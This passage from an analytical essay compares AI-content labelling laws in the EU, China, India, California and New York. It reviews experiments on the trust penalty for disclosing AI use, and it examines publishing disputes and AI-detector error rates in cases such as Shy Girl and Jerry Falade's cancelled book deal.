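|---|---|
| Summary of a newspaper article, under the editor-in-chief's control | No |
| Academic blog post, after internal peer review at the research centre responsible | No |
| Public safety warning, approved by an official of the agency responsible | No |
| Articles on EU policy, posted without deliberate review | Yes |
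| Articles edited by a second AI system, then checked by a person for grammar | Yes |
| Self-published book on climate change, with no competent reviewer | Yes |

The label on the climate book must be visible to readers, so its author could not meet the duty by answering Amazon's private question about AI.

The exemption would no longer apply if a colleague had a chatbot rewrite half of the tram feature after the magazine's editor approved it. The magazine would then have to review the new version or label it.

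Neither condition requires the reviewer to know that AI was involved. The magazine's editor could meet both by thoroughly checking the tram history, including the 1938 passenger figure, even if the freelancer never mentioned the chatbot. Article 50 therefore doesn't require the disclosure to gatekeepers that journals and newsrooms depend on.

### Does the exemption reward responsibility?

The best argument for the exemption is that checking a text often helps readers more than labelling it. Labels on the AI-flagged newspaper articles that Russell and colleagues checked would have warned readers but left the false claims in place. The EU rule lets a publisher avoid the label by paying someone to find the errors, and gives readers a named party to complain to, much like the guarantor Schuklenk wants for journal articles.

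Careful publications already edit and check what they print, so the exemption requires little change from them, and their readers need never learn about the AI. The European Commission gives academic peer review as an example of human review, so a journal article with an AI-drafted introduction would normally go unlabelled. A listed company's AI-generated sustainability report can also qualify once professionals such as its compliance staff have reviewed it. Publishers have an interest in these exemptions. The day after the duty began, Montti (2026), in *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions*, told readers of a trade site for web marketers that there were four ways to qualify.

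So the exemption probably encourages websites that would otherwise publish AI text unread to take responsibility for it, and it leaves most professional writing unlabelled. This is a reasonable answer to the argument about reliability, but it doesn't address credit or deception, because a reader who wrongly believes a columnist wrote her own column is still mistaken if the column was fact-checked. The copyright exemption in New York's pending news bill has the opposite weakness. It depends on how much a human wrote, so an article could go unlabelled without anyone having checked it.

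Outsiders also can't see whether a review took place. In *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, the law firm William Fry concludes that organisations will need documented editorial workflows that name who is responsible. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, calls for such procedures from most deployers who rely on the exemption. According to Orrick, media companies may use their existing procedures.

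A regulator that suspects one editor approved 40 AI articles in an afternoon would need the newspaper's records to prove it, and a small newsroom may keep very few. Requiring a record of who reviewed each AI text, and when, would make the exemption much easier to trust. This would add some paperwork, but it would take less work than the review itself.

### Dates, regulators and fines

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Toolmakers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking output, but deployers got no extension. A magazine that generated an article in July and published it in September had to label it unless the exemption applied, whereas deepfakes made before August need no label.

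National market surveillance authorities, which also check whether products meet EU rules, do most of the enforcement. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the Commission's AI Office handles systems whose supplier also built the underlying model, and AI built into very large platforms or search engines. The AI Office therefore oversees the marking of ChatGPT's output, while national authorities would handle an unlabelled article in a local newspaper. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain.

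Many EU countries had not yet designated all the authorities that the AI Act requires. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found in March that the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries for 27 member states. By 17 June, artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that follows the Act, counted nine countries that had designated both required kinds of authority, 12 that had partly done so, and six that had designated none.

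The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is the lower of the two, so a small publisher with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000. No regulator appears to have announced a fine or a formal case under Article 50 by early December 2026. That is not very surprising after four months, particularly as the transition for older systems had just ended. Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) reported that experts warned technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement.

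The Act leaves toolmakers free to choose a marking method, but those who sign the code of practice commit to both a signed record and a watermark for images, audio and video shared online. For plain text they commit only to a watermark, and passages under 200 tokens need none. Deployers who sign commit to an icon or label built around the letters "AI", which for text can go near the headline.

According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed by 18 November, with 103 accepting the toolmakers' section and 219 the deployers' section. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed as toolmakers. The image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno were not on the list. They can comply in other ways, but regulators may ask companies that haven't signed for more evidence.

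### China binds everyone who handles the file

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. Makers of AI tools must put a hidden label in the file's metadata, and a visible or audible label on kinds of content, including text, that might confuse the public. Users who post AI content must declare it. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter or forge the labels.

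Platforms have to check posts for signs of AI and tell viewers how strong the evidence is. If a platform finds the hidden label, it marks the post as AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the user declares AI use, the platform marks the post as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects other signs of AI, it marks the post as suspected AI content. This is more honest than using a single label, because a detector's guess is less reliable than a toolmaker's record.

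A user can ask the toolmaker for a copy without the visible label. The user then takes on the duty to label it, and the toolmaker must keep a record of the request for at least six months. The measures have no general exemption for text that an editor has checked. EU law binds only the toolmaker in the hobbyist's case, while Chinese law places duties on the toolmaker, the platform and the hobbyist.

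In February 2026, China's internet regulator announced that it had penalised more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. The figures show that breaking the rules has consequences, but not how many people follow them, because the regulator didn't report how much AI content users had posted in total. The campaign also targeted false and otherwise banned material, so some of the penalties may not have been for missing labels. China's government also controls what people may publish, which gives it reasons besides honesty to want every post to be traceable.

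### India checks declarations, and California waits for platforms

India's rules, in force since 20 February 2026, cover realistic AI images, audio and video but not text. Online services that offer tools for making such material must label it and, where technically feasible, attach a permanent record of its origin. On social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India, people must declare AI content when they upload it. The platform must then verify the declaration by technical means and label the AI content. Routine editing, such as colour correction or noise reduction, is exempt if it doesn't materially change the content.

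A platform that knowingly lets unlabelled material through can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post. That is a serious threat to a large company, but it doesn't make AI material easier to detect. In Indicator's tests, platforms missed many AI images, including images from companies that say they mark their output. A platform that fears liability may label anything doubtful, including ordinary photographs.

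California's AI Transparency Act applies to makers of AI tools with more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in AI images, audio and video, offer a free detection tool, and let users add a visible label. The law doesn't require users to add that label, and it doesn't cover text.

Lawmakers amended the Act in 2025, moving the toolmakers' starting date from January to 2 August 2026 and adding duties for other companies. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance records that follow common standards, show users what they find, and not knowingly strip the records out. Camera makers' duties begin in 2028. Until the platforms' duty begins, a picture can be well marked under the Californian law and still reach the commuter with no visible label. The platforms' duty addresses this problem, except when a screenshot has already removed the record.

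### Invented actors and campaign videos

Since 9 June 2026, New York has required anyone who produces a commercial advertisement to conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" they know it contains. A synthetic performer is a computer-made figure that seems to be a human performer but isn't recognisable as any real person. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Newspapers and broadcasters that merely carry the advertisement are not liable. The law exempts audio advertisements, AI used only to translate a human performer's words, and advertisements for films, games and similar works that use the synthetic performer in the same way as the work itself.

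New York's law would require the tram company to disclose a smiling AI passenger in an advertisement, but not an AI-generated tram with roomier seats than the real one. Ordinary rules against misleading advertising would still apply to the tram. EU law would require disclosure in both cases, because the European Commission treats both realistic synthetic influencers and AI images that make a product look better than it is as deepfakes. A real car in front of an AI-generated landscape needs no label as long as the advertisement doesn't mislead people about the car.

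New York's law covers people selling goods and services, so it doesn't apply to election campaigns. It also leaves out fakes of recognisable people, which are usually the main worry in politics. By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos for the US midterm elections that were made at least partly with AI. More than 70% did not disclose it, Fortune reported.

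No federal law required campaigns to disclose AI use in their advertisements, and in 2024 the Federal Election Commission declined to write a rule specifically for AI in them. By the end of 2025, 28 states had laws on deceptive AI in election material. Many require a disclaimer, but they tend to be narrow. Florida's law applies when AI shows a real person doing something that never happened and the advertisement is meant to harm a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot question. Under such a law, a campaign that used an AI picture of a factory in place of stock footage would not have to disclose it. Some state laws are also vulnerable in court. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down, on free-speech grounds, a California law against deceptive election deepfakes.

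Some states required disclosure for some kinds of video. The 70% figure shows how rarely campaigns disclosed AI use when most of them probably didn't have to. It doesn't show how many campaigns broke a law, because that depends on what each video depicted and where it ran.

### The laws side by side

The EU's two duties appear separately here because they bind different parties.

| Law | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Main exemptions | Penalty |
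|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, marking | Toolmakers | Generating or substantially altering text, images, audio or video | Standard editing; source code | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, visible disclosure | Deployers | Deepfakes; published AI text on matters of public interest | Private use; text with human review and editorial responsibility | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
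| China's labelling measures | Toolmakers, platforms and users | Generating, carrying or posting AI content | Toolmaker may omit the visible label if the user takes on the duty | Depends on other Chinese laws |
| India's 2026 rules | Online services with AI tools, large platforms and their users | Realistic AI images, audio or video | Text; routine editing | Platforms can lose protection from liability for users' posts |
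| California's AI Transparency Act | Toolmakers with over a million monthly users; large platforms from 2027 | AI images, audio or video | Text; smaller toolmakers | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |
| New York's advertising law | Whoever knowingly produces the advertisement | A synthetic performer | Audio; translation; some advertisements for films and games | $1,000, then $5,000 |

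## What does disclosure cost the person who discloses?

Following these rules may hurt a creator's reputation. If the freelancer tells the magazine's readers that a chatbot drafted two of her paragraphs, some of them may think less of her, and so may the next editor she writes to. Many academic authors worry about this too. Since 2023, researchers have run dozens of experiments to test whether disclosure makes people think less of the discloser. Most suggest that it does, although the penalty varies a good deal and sometimes disappears.

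### Trust in the person

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona report 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (2025). More than 5,000 participants judged people or organisations doing ordinary work, such as grading, writing a cover letter or designing graphics. In every experiment, participants had less trust in those who disclosed AI use. The university's summary, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), gives three of the results: students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading fell by 16%, investors' trust in firms whose advertisements disclosed AI by 18%, and clients' trust in graphic designers by 20%.

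Schilke and Reimann also tried gentler statements, such as that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed its output. Trust still fell, though less among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. But these percentages don't translate directly into lost income. A designer whose clients trust her 20% less won't necessarily lose a fifth of them, because they can also look at her portfolio and prices.

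A follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), tested an explanation using written scenarios. The results fit a chain in which disclosure makes someone's way of working seem unusual, which makes them seem less committed to the job, then less authentic, and finally less trustworthy. If this explanation is right, readers could trust the freelancer less just because they suspected she had taken the easy way out, even if they found nothing wrong with the tram history.

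Experiments have found that people can be judged more harshly for using AI in offices and creative work. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. People who used AI at work expected others to doubt their competence and motivation, and others did. These doubts also affected how participants assessed job candidates. In *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation*, McGuire compared creators who had worked with AI to creators who had worked with another person. Participants rated the work about equally but judged the creators who had used AI more harshly.

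### Hans Zimmer and the student

Joel Carnevale, Anand Benegal and Lynne Vincent tested whether a famous creator gets more leeway than a beginner after disclosing AI use, in a study published in *Academy of Management Discoveries* in January 2026. *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* (Carnevale, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which all participants heard the same short piece from a video game soundtrack. The researchers told some of them that the film composer Hans Zimmer had written it, and others that a first-year music student had. Some participants in each group also read that the composer had worked "in collaboration with AI technology".

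The mention of AI damaged the reputations of both Zimmer and the student. Zimmer's fame helped him only in that participants assumed he had relied on AI less than the student had. He is a slightly awkward test case because he has said that he wouldn't compose with AI, according to Florida International University's *AI may boost productivity — but it can hurt a creator’s reputation* (2026). Participants who knew this might have judged him for hypocrisy as well as for using AI.

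In the second experiment, participants judged an advertising employee known for creativity. In different versions, the employee disclosed using AI for creative work, disclosed using it only for administrative tasks such as scheduling meetings, said they avoided AI on principle, or didn't mention it. Disclosing creative use hurt the employee's reputation. Disclosing administrative use hurt it only slightly less, which is hard to defend, since scheduling has no bearing on whether an advertising idea is original. Employees who said they avoided AI had no better reputation than those who didn't mention it.

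The university calls the composers' losses substantial but gives no figures. The study also didn't vary how much AI the creator used, so it can't show whether composers lose less by disclosing that they removed background noise with AI than by disclosing that they generated the tune with it.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) found that people rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had produced it or helped with it. The average drop was about 6.2% across 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, according to SmarterArticles' *Confess and Pay* (2026). None of the researchers' attempts to remove the penalty worked, including giving the AI a name and a gender and presenting the work as a genuine collaboration. But they finished the experiments in June 2024, when far fewer people used AI.

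### Labels on news

Disclosing AI use can make readers trust a news story less. WYSO's *People want journalists to say when they use AI* (2026) reports on surveys by Trusting News, a project that advises journalists. In those surveys, 94% of respondents wanted journalists to disclose AI use, but 42% said they were less likely to trust a story after seeing a disclosure.

In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon gave 1,483 Americans one of three AI-generated articles from an invented outlet. On a scale from 0 to 10, trust in the outlet averaged 5.9 among readers who saw no AI label and 5.5 among those who saw one. Both groups considered the article itself equally accurate and fair. Most of the drop in trust came from people who already trusted the news and knew how journalists work.

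Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 adults in Britain an article about universal basic income, with or without a note saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the range. It also made readers less interested in the policy, but no less likely to support it. The small effect deserves some weight because the participants were a random sample of the population, whereas many similar experiments rely on people who sign up for online surveys.

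Both teams found that giving readers more information softened the effect. The label did little damage when Toff and Simon's articles listed their sources at the end. Wang and colleagues told half their participants beforehand what generative AI is and that news articles increasingly involve it. This reduced the loss of perceived accuracy, although the team had expected it to make the label more harmful.

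Explaining what AI did in a particular story works less well. *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI* (Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese, 2026) tested disclosures for different newsroom tasks on 683 people and found that every disclosure lowered trust, though not among every type of reader. The wording makes some difference. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* reports that readers find messages labeled "AI-generated" less credible than those labeled "AI-assisted".

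*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) compared a one-line disclosure note with a full paragraph. Trust was about the same with the one-line note as with no note. The paragraph lowered trust in lifestyle articles. Readers who saw it chose to subscribe to the outlet in 28% of sessions, against 50% with no note, although this difference could be due to chance. Of the 34 readers, 22 said they preferred the longer version. The sample was very small, and the paragraphs also disclosed more AI use. For lightly edited articles, the short note mentioned an extra layer of editing, while the paragraph listed structuring, language and fact-check suggestions. Readers may have reacted to the longer list of tasks rather than to the level of detail.

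### When nobody minds

Some experiments find no penalty. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages* describes one in which policy messages shifted readers' support by an average of 9.74 percentage points, whether they were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants discussed a policy with a chatbot. Their support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without an AI label and by 13.1 points with one. Nearly all of them remembered the label, and it didn't make the chatbot seem colder or more manipulative.

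These studies tested whether a message persuaded people, and the chatbot had no human author whom anyone could accuse of laziness. Their results are therefore compatible with McGuire's finding that AI use harms the creator's reputation more than the work's.

*AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) measured behaviour by showing 2,870 British adults an article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image, then offering them the outlet's newsletter. Between 36.5% and 39.3% signed up in every group, labelled or not. But 47% of those who saw the real photograph without a credit thought it was AI-generated, and people who believed an image was AI were about ten percentage points less likely to sign up, even when it was real. Some of them may have suspected the image because they already distrusted the outlet. Still, a photographer who has never used AI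 could face part of the penalty because readers mistake real photographs for AI images.

### The freelancer's sums

Suppose the freelancer expects a note about the chatbot to cost her $300 in lost work. If she keeps quiet, she loses nothing unless someone finds out. If the chance of that is *p* and exposure would cost her *E*, silence costs her *p* × *E* on average, and disclosing is cheaper only when *p* × *E* is more than $300. In the table, she estimates *p* at 5%.

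| Cost of exposure | Average cost of silence | Disclosing is cheaper if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $15 | Never cheaper |
| $600 | $30 | 50% |
| $3,000 | $150 | 10% |
| $9,000 | $450 | About 3% |

If getting caught hiding AI use costs someone no more than disclosing it, they have no financial reason to disclose, however carefully anyone checks. If the chance of getting caught is 5%, getting caught has to cost 20 times as much as disclosing for the two choices to have the same expected cost.

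There is good evidence that people lose more trust when someone else reveals their AI use than when they disclose it themselves. Schilke and Reimann found this when, for instance, somebody ran a detector. Long, Oyewole and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found the same for an institution. They showed 1,500 Americans health messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a US public health agency. Some participants learned at the start that AI had generated the messages, and others only at the end. Both groups trusted the agency less than people who were told nothing about AI and didn't suspect it, but learning at the end reduced trust more.

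These experiments measure trust, so the freelancer can't use them to work out whether exposure would cost her $600 or $9,000. Dismissal or a retraction would raise that cost. If she keeps quiet about 20 features, each with a separate 5% risk of exposure, she has a 64% chance of being exposed at least once. If a single admission would settle the matter with her editors for $300, silence has the higher expected cost when exposure would cost her more than about $470. If she would lose $300 each time she disclosed, disclosing for all 20 features would cost her $6,000, and she would probably keep quiet.

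Few writers would make this calculation, and many disclose because they think they should. But if a rule relies on creators to volunteer the information, disclosing is against their interests whenever detection is unlikely. A magazine making the decision would also be tempted not to disclose, because readers in Toff and Simon's study were disappointed in the outlet. But the magazine has more ways to limit the damage, such as printing the sources beside the note and applying one policy to all its writers so that no one looks like an exception.

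### Would it help to ask everyone?

If conscientious writers are the only ones who disclose, a freelancer who does so looks worse than rivals who use the same chatbot and keep quiet. Asking every writer to state whether they used AI, and making an answer compulsory, could fix that if they all answered truthfully. The freelancer would then look worse only than writers who hadn't used AI.

Asking about AI use wouldn't remove the penalty for disclosing it, since Schilke and Reimann found that mandatory disclosure lowered trust just as voluntary disclosure did. It also wouldn't stop her rivals from lying. In Carnevale's advertising experiment, denying AI use neither helped nor hurt compared with silence, so a rival who falsely answered "no" would be about as well off as before. The question could still change her decision, because hiding AI use would then require a lie, which an editor is less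 likely to forgive than an omission. At a 5% risk of exposure, raising the cost of being exposed from $3,000 to $9,000 would be enough to make disclosure the cheaper choice.

If everyone answered honestly, AI use might also seem less unusual, and in Schilke and Reimann's follow-up the loss of trust began with AI use seeming unusual. But readers could get used to chatbots and still think the freelancer had taken a shortcut. Schilke and Reimann say in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* that it is unclear whether the penalty will fade. Keeping the answers between writers and editors would spare the freelancer the readers' reaction, but the job-candidate results from Reif and colleagues suggest that people who hand out work also penalise AI use.

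### Would it help if someone else applied the label?

If the toolmaker or the news app labelled AI work automatically, the freelancer could no longer gain by keeping quiet. But readers might take the label, particularly one from a detector, as a sign that she had been hiding something, and she would then suffer the larger penalty for exposure. A routine label on every AI image would probably seem less like an accusation. The newsletter experiment is mildly encouraging, although the outlet labelled its own picture.

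Automatic labels may also change how people work. In *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, participants made pictures with an image generator under different disclosure rules. When they expected the audience to see an AI label, most left the picture to the generator because they feared the audience wouldn't recognise their part in it. A simple label would, after all, be the same after three hours of careful work as after one prompt. The audience could tell that the resulting pictures were mostly the machine's work, whether or not they saw the label.

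### Is the penalty fair?

One reply is that creators have no right to complain. People are free to prefer work made by humans, and if they like a story less on learning that AI helped to write it, they are using the information as they should. The creative writing experiments support this reply to some extent. Raj, Berg and Seamans found that readers gave lower ratings because the writing seemed less authentic to them, and a reader who wants to hear from another person isn't wrong to care about that.

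A penalty is harder to defend when it rests on a false belief or hurts the audience. Long and colleagues took their health messages from the CDC's Instagram account and, as far as they knew, no AI had been involved. Participants who saw an AI disclosure at the start still found the messages less credible and retained 17% less of the information, which covered subjects such as detecting melanoma. Losing trust in a writer because she used AI to proofread also seems disproportionate, at least when all the ideas were her own.

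Even a fair penalty for using AI falls on the wrong people if it reaches only those who admit to it. A reader who values human work doesn't benefit when a freelancer discloses AI use and loses a commission to a rival who lied. The fairness of the penalty is therefore a reason to make concealment riskier, not to leave disclosure to each writer's conscience.

Carnevale found that audiences did not reward creators for saying they used no AI, which is puzzling if those audiences value human work. Perhaps they already assumed that a person had made the work, so creators who said nothing got the same credit. The readers who took a real news photograph for an AI image had stopped making that assumption. If their suspicion spreads, creators who avoid AI will have more reason to say so, but they will also need a way to show it is true.

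## How is undisclosed AI use proved and punished?

A novelist may have to show that she wrote her book before anyone will pay her for it. Authors promise in their contracts that a book is their own work, and in 2026 several authors lost deals because an agent or publisher doubted that promise. At least three of them deny letting AI write the text, and no court seems to have tested their denials.

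### What the author promises

Standard publishing contracts contain a warranty, a legally binding statement by the author that the text is original to her. The Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question* explains that "original" here means created by a human, as it does in copyright law. An author who includes more than a minimal amount of AI text without telling her publisher may therefore have broken the contract, and the publisher may be able to end it. The Guild thinks an entirely AI-generated plot, or characters taken wholesale from a chatbot, could also break the warranty. A publisher can agree to AI text, for instance in a novel where a character talks to a chatbot, and the Guild advises authors to get that permission written into the contract.

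Publishers also have a financial reason to care. American copyright does not protect machine-generated text, and the US Copyright Office does not count writing prompts as human authorship. A publisher that pays for exclusive rights might therefore be unable to stop other people from copying the AI passages. According to the Authors Guild, an author who knowingly leaves AI-generated content out of a copyright registration may also be committing fraud on the Copyright Office. British publishers have less to fear because, as Wall points out in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*, UK law protects computer-generated works, though without some of the rights a human author has.

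The warranty does not specify how much AI text is too much. The Guild's model clause, quoted by the writers' blog Kill Zone (2026), requires authors to disclose any AI-generated text and limits it to either a trivial amount or 5% of the manuscript. Suppose the freelancer sells a publisher an 80,000-word collection of her transport articles, including the 250 words on the old tram network that the chatbot drafted. Those words make up 0.3% of the book, well below a 5% limit, but she still has to disclose them. The limit would allow 4,000 words, a whole chapter in some books. It is also hard to enforce, because the publisher has to rely on a detector or the author's own estimate.

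### *Shy Girl*

Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. A few months later, a Reddit user who claimed to be a book editor argued that AI had written it. According to Wall, the evidence was that almost every noun had an adjective, similes and lists of three were everywhere, and certain words kept recurring. Chatbots do write like this, but so do some of the people they learned from.

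Hachette published the book in Britain that autumn and planned an American edition for April 2026. In March, a *New York Times* reporter approached the company with evidence that the novel appeared to be AI-generated. Later the same day, Hachette cancelled the American edition and stopped selling the British one, which had sold 1,800 print copies according to The Washington Times (2026). Hachette said it had conducted "a thorough and lengthy review" but did not publish the findings. It also said it decided to cancel before the article appeared, according to *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated* (Somers, 2026), but it is unclear whether it would have done so if the reporter had not contacted it.

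Readers had been complaining for months, so Hachette had plenty of time to ask questions. Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) quotes a contributing editor at the magazine who finds it hard to believe that nobody connected with the book knew about the complaints. Publishers often buy self-published novels because people are discussing them online.

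Ballard denies using AI to write the book. She says that an acquaintance she hired to edit the self-published version used AI without her knowledge, and that she can't explain further because she plans to sue. By her account, AI had some part in the text, so the remaining dispute is about who used it and how much of the writing it changed.

### Jerry Falade's novel

In July 2026, Minotaur Books, part of Macmillan, outbid 13 other publishers for *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, a crime novel by Jerry Falade, a doctoral student at Southern Methodist University. It reportedly offered $2.4 million for two books. Falade's agents withdrew the manuscript while other auctions were still going on. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* quotes their email to publishers, which said they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved from origin to completion".

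The agents said they had checked with Falade during the submission process and trusted his assurance that he had not used AI in the writing or editing. They did not say that AI had written the book. KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* reports that one of the agents, Marc Gerald, said Falade gave conflicting answers after an editor raised concerns. Falade says nobody asked him about AI. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had used it for research but not to write the book.

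The two sides may have understood the question differently. A novelist who thinks only of his prose might say he didn't use AI, then seem to change his story when he later mentions using it for research. His answers may also have changed in a more serious way that the agents have not described. If the agents had sent him a form with separate questions about research, editing and drafting, both sides could now refer to his written answers.

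It is also unclear whether a detector played any part. Falade feared that somebody had run his book through faulty software. Gerald denied this, but Arts Lounge NYC (2026) reports that detection systems had prompted the concerns.

Some summaries of the case get basic facts wrong. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *US Publisher Cancels $2.4 Million Book Deal Over Suspected AI-Generated Content* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the cancellation to Minotaur and gives the author's name as "Jerry Valade". Whether the agents or the publisher acted matters because a publisher that ends a signed contract over a broken warranty may have to prove the breach, whereas agents can just stop selling a book. According to Plagiarism Today, the agents must have had serious doubts to give up a commission of at least $300,000. They probably did, but agents also have to sell other books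 to the same editors, so their reputation for honesty could easily be worth more to them than one commission.

Falade believes race played a part. *$2M Book Deal for Black Author Falls Apart Over AI Use Allegations* (Katsha, 2026) quotes his statement to the *Guardian* that three Black authors had received major deals that year and that suspicions about AI had disrupted all three. He did not name the other two. He added that popular white writers who talk openly about using AI are "still doing fine". Arts Lounge NYC reports similar complaints from other writers, who say people often treat accusations against Black authors as conclusive before anyone has investigated.

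Three cases are too few to show how often this happens, and writers who are open about using AI haven't broken a promise to disclose it. But bias could easily enter before any investigation starts, when an editor decides which manuscripts seem too good to be true. Suppose a publisher tested every manuscript by a Black author and one in five by white authors. Even if the detector made mistakes at the same rate for everyone, an innocent Black author would be five times as likely to be wrongly flagged. Checking for this kind of bias would require knowing whose manuscripts publishers test and what they do after a flag.

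### What a detector measures

Companies typically build AI detectors by training a model on large collections of human and AI writing until it can tell them apart. The model learns statistical patterns such as sentence rhythm, vocabulary and how predictable each word is. It then scores new text, and the company sets the threshold at which the software reports AI. A lower threshold catches more AI writing but also flags more people who wrote every word themselves. Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, reports that the maker of Pangram, the detector agents and publishers mostly use, says it would rather miss AI text than accuse a human.

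The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* tested five detectors on ten of the Guild's own articles. All ten dated from 2022 or earlier, so an accurate detector should have found almost no AI in them.

| Detector | Share of each article reported as AI | Articles scoring above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0 of 10 |
| Originality.ai | 0% to 1% | 0 of 10 |
| Grammarly | 0% to 9% | 0 of 10 |
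| ZeroGPT | 5% to 76% | 4 of 10 |
| Sidekicker.ai | 71% to 100% | 10 of 10 |

The test is good evidence against Sidekicker.ai and ZeroGPT, which gave an obituary of Joan Didion a score of 66%. It is weaker evidence in favor of the other three, because a detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of all human articles would still have about a 6% chance of making no mistakes on ten. The Guild also argues that skilled human prose may be almost impossible to distinguish from AI writing, because AI learned from such prose. Its own results hardly support this, since three of the five tools had little trouble with professionally written articles.

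Larger tests suggest that the best detectors rarely flag human work. On writing from before chatbots were common, Pangram wrongly flagged about 0.1% of newspaper opinion pieces, and the cancer journals' detector wrongly flagged about 0.2% of abstracts. Neither test included novels, where dialogue, dialect and deliberate repetition might change the error rate.

These three tests used only human writing, so a program that labeled every text as human would have scored perfectly. The tests therefore can't measure how much AI text a detector misses.

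### How many flagged authors are innocent?

Suppose publishers receive 1,000 manuscripts, of which 100 contain AI text. A detector flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That makes 90 correct flags and nine mistaken ones, so about 9% of the flagged authors are innocent. An editor looking at a flagged manuscript needs this 9% figure, because the 1% error rate is the share of all human-written manuscripts that are wrongly flagged.

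If *p* is the share of manuscripts with AI text, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human manuscripts that it wrongly flags, then

innocent share of flagged authors = *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*)

The result depends heavily on *p*. The table keeps the same detector and changes only the number of manuscripts with AI text.

| Manuscripts with AI text, per 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Innocent share of flagged authors |
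|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| 50 | 45 | 9.5 | 17% |
| 10 | 9 | 9.9 | 52% |

When only one manuscript in 100 contains AI text, more than half of the flagged authors are innocent, even though the detector is as accurate as before. An agent should therefore worry more about a flag on an unsolicited submission in a genre full of AI-generated books than about the same flag on a manuscript by a novelist she has worked with for 20 years. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% cuts the share of flagged authors who are innocent to 10% when one manuscript in 100 contains AI text, and to 1% when one in ten does.

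A detector also has many chances to make a mistake in a novel. An 80,000-word book contains 200 passages of 400 words, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human-written passages would flag about two in an entirely human book. Several flagged chapters are therefore much stronger evidence than a couple of flagged paragraphs. According to Friedman, Pangram marks the suspect passages, so an editor can see the difference. She also thinks most people who call detection inaccurate have relied on outdated information, free versions or short samples.

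Even a correct flag shows only that the text contains AI writing, not who put it there or whether it exceeds what the contract allows.

### Eleven drafts and a notebook

In November 2026, the British agent Sara O'Keefe stopped representing Kathryn O'Connor Mertens and began undoing the deals she had made for Mertens's debut novel, *Wild Horse Country*. O'Keefe explained why in a letter that Schmidt reposted. When O'Keefe took her on, Mertens said that she had not used AI, and the agency's contract banned it for anything beyond background research. O'Keefe ran portions of the novel through two detectors, from Grammarly and Winston AI, and both classified them as human-written. A UK publisher then ran the book through Pangram, which flagged AI-generated text.

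Mertens denies that a language model wrote any of her prose, but admits using Grammarly's punctuation, grammar and formatting tools. She showed O'Keefe 11 drafts and a notebook of character notes and plans. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that she also cites her research as proof.

It makes little sense to give the three detectors equal weight, even though two of the results were in her favour. The Guild's test shows that Grammarly's detector rarely mistakes human writing for AI, but it doesn't show that the detector is good at catching AI. O'Keefe had also checked only portions of the book, so any AI text might have been elsewhere.

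Friedman argues that drafts prove very little, because a writer can give a chatbot all her notes and early versions and ask it to repair a plot hole or improve the pacing. She will still have a genuine folder of drafts, and the chatbot will have done better work by using them. Drafts can also be evidence against a writer. Thélyson Orélien's novel *It Was That or Die* was longlisted for the Prix Goncourt, the French literary prize, before people accused him of using AI. His Canadian publisher dropped him after finding evidence of AI use in early versions of the manuscript.

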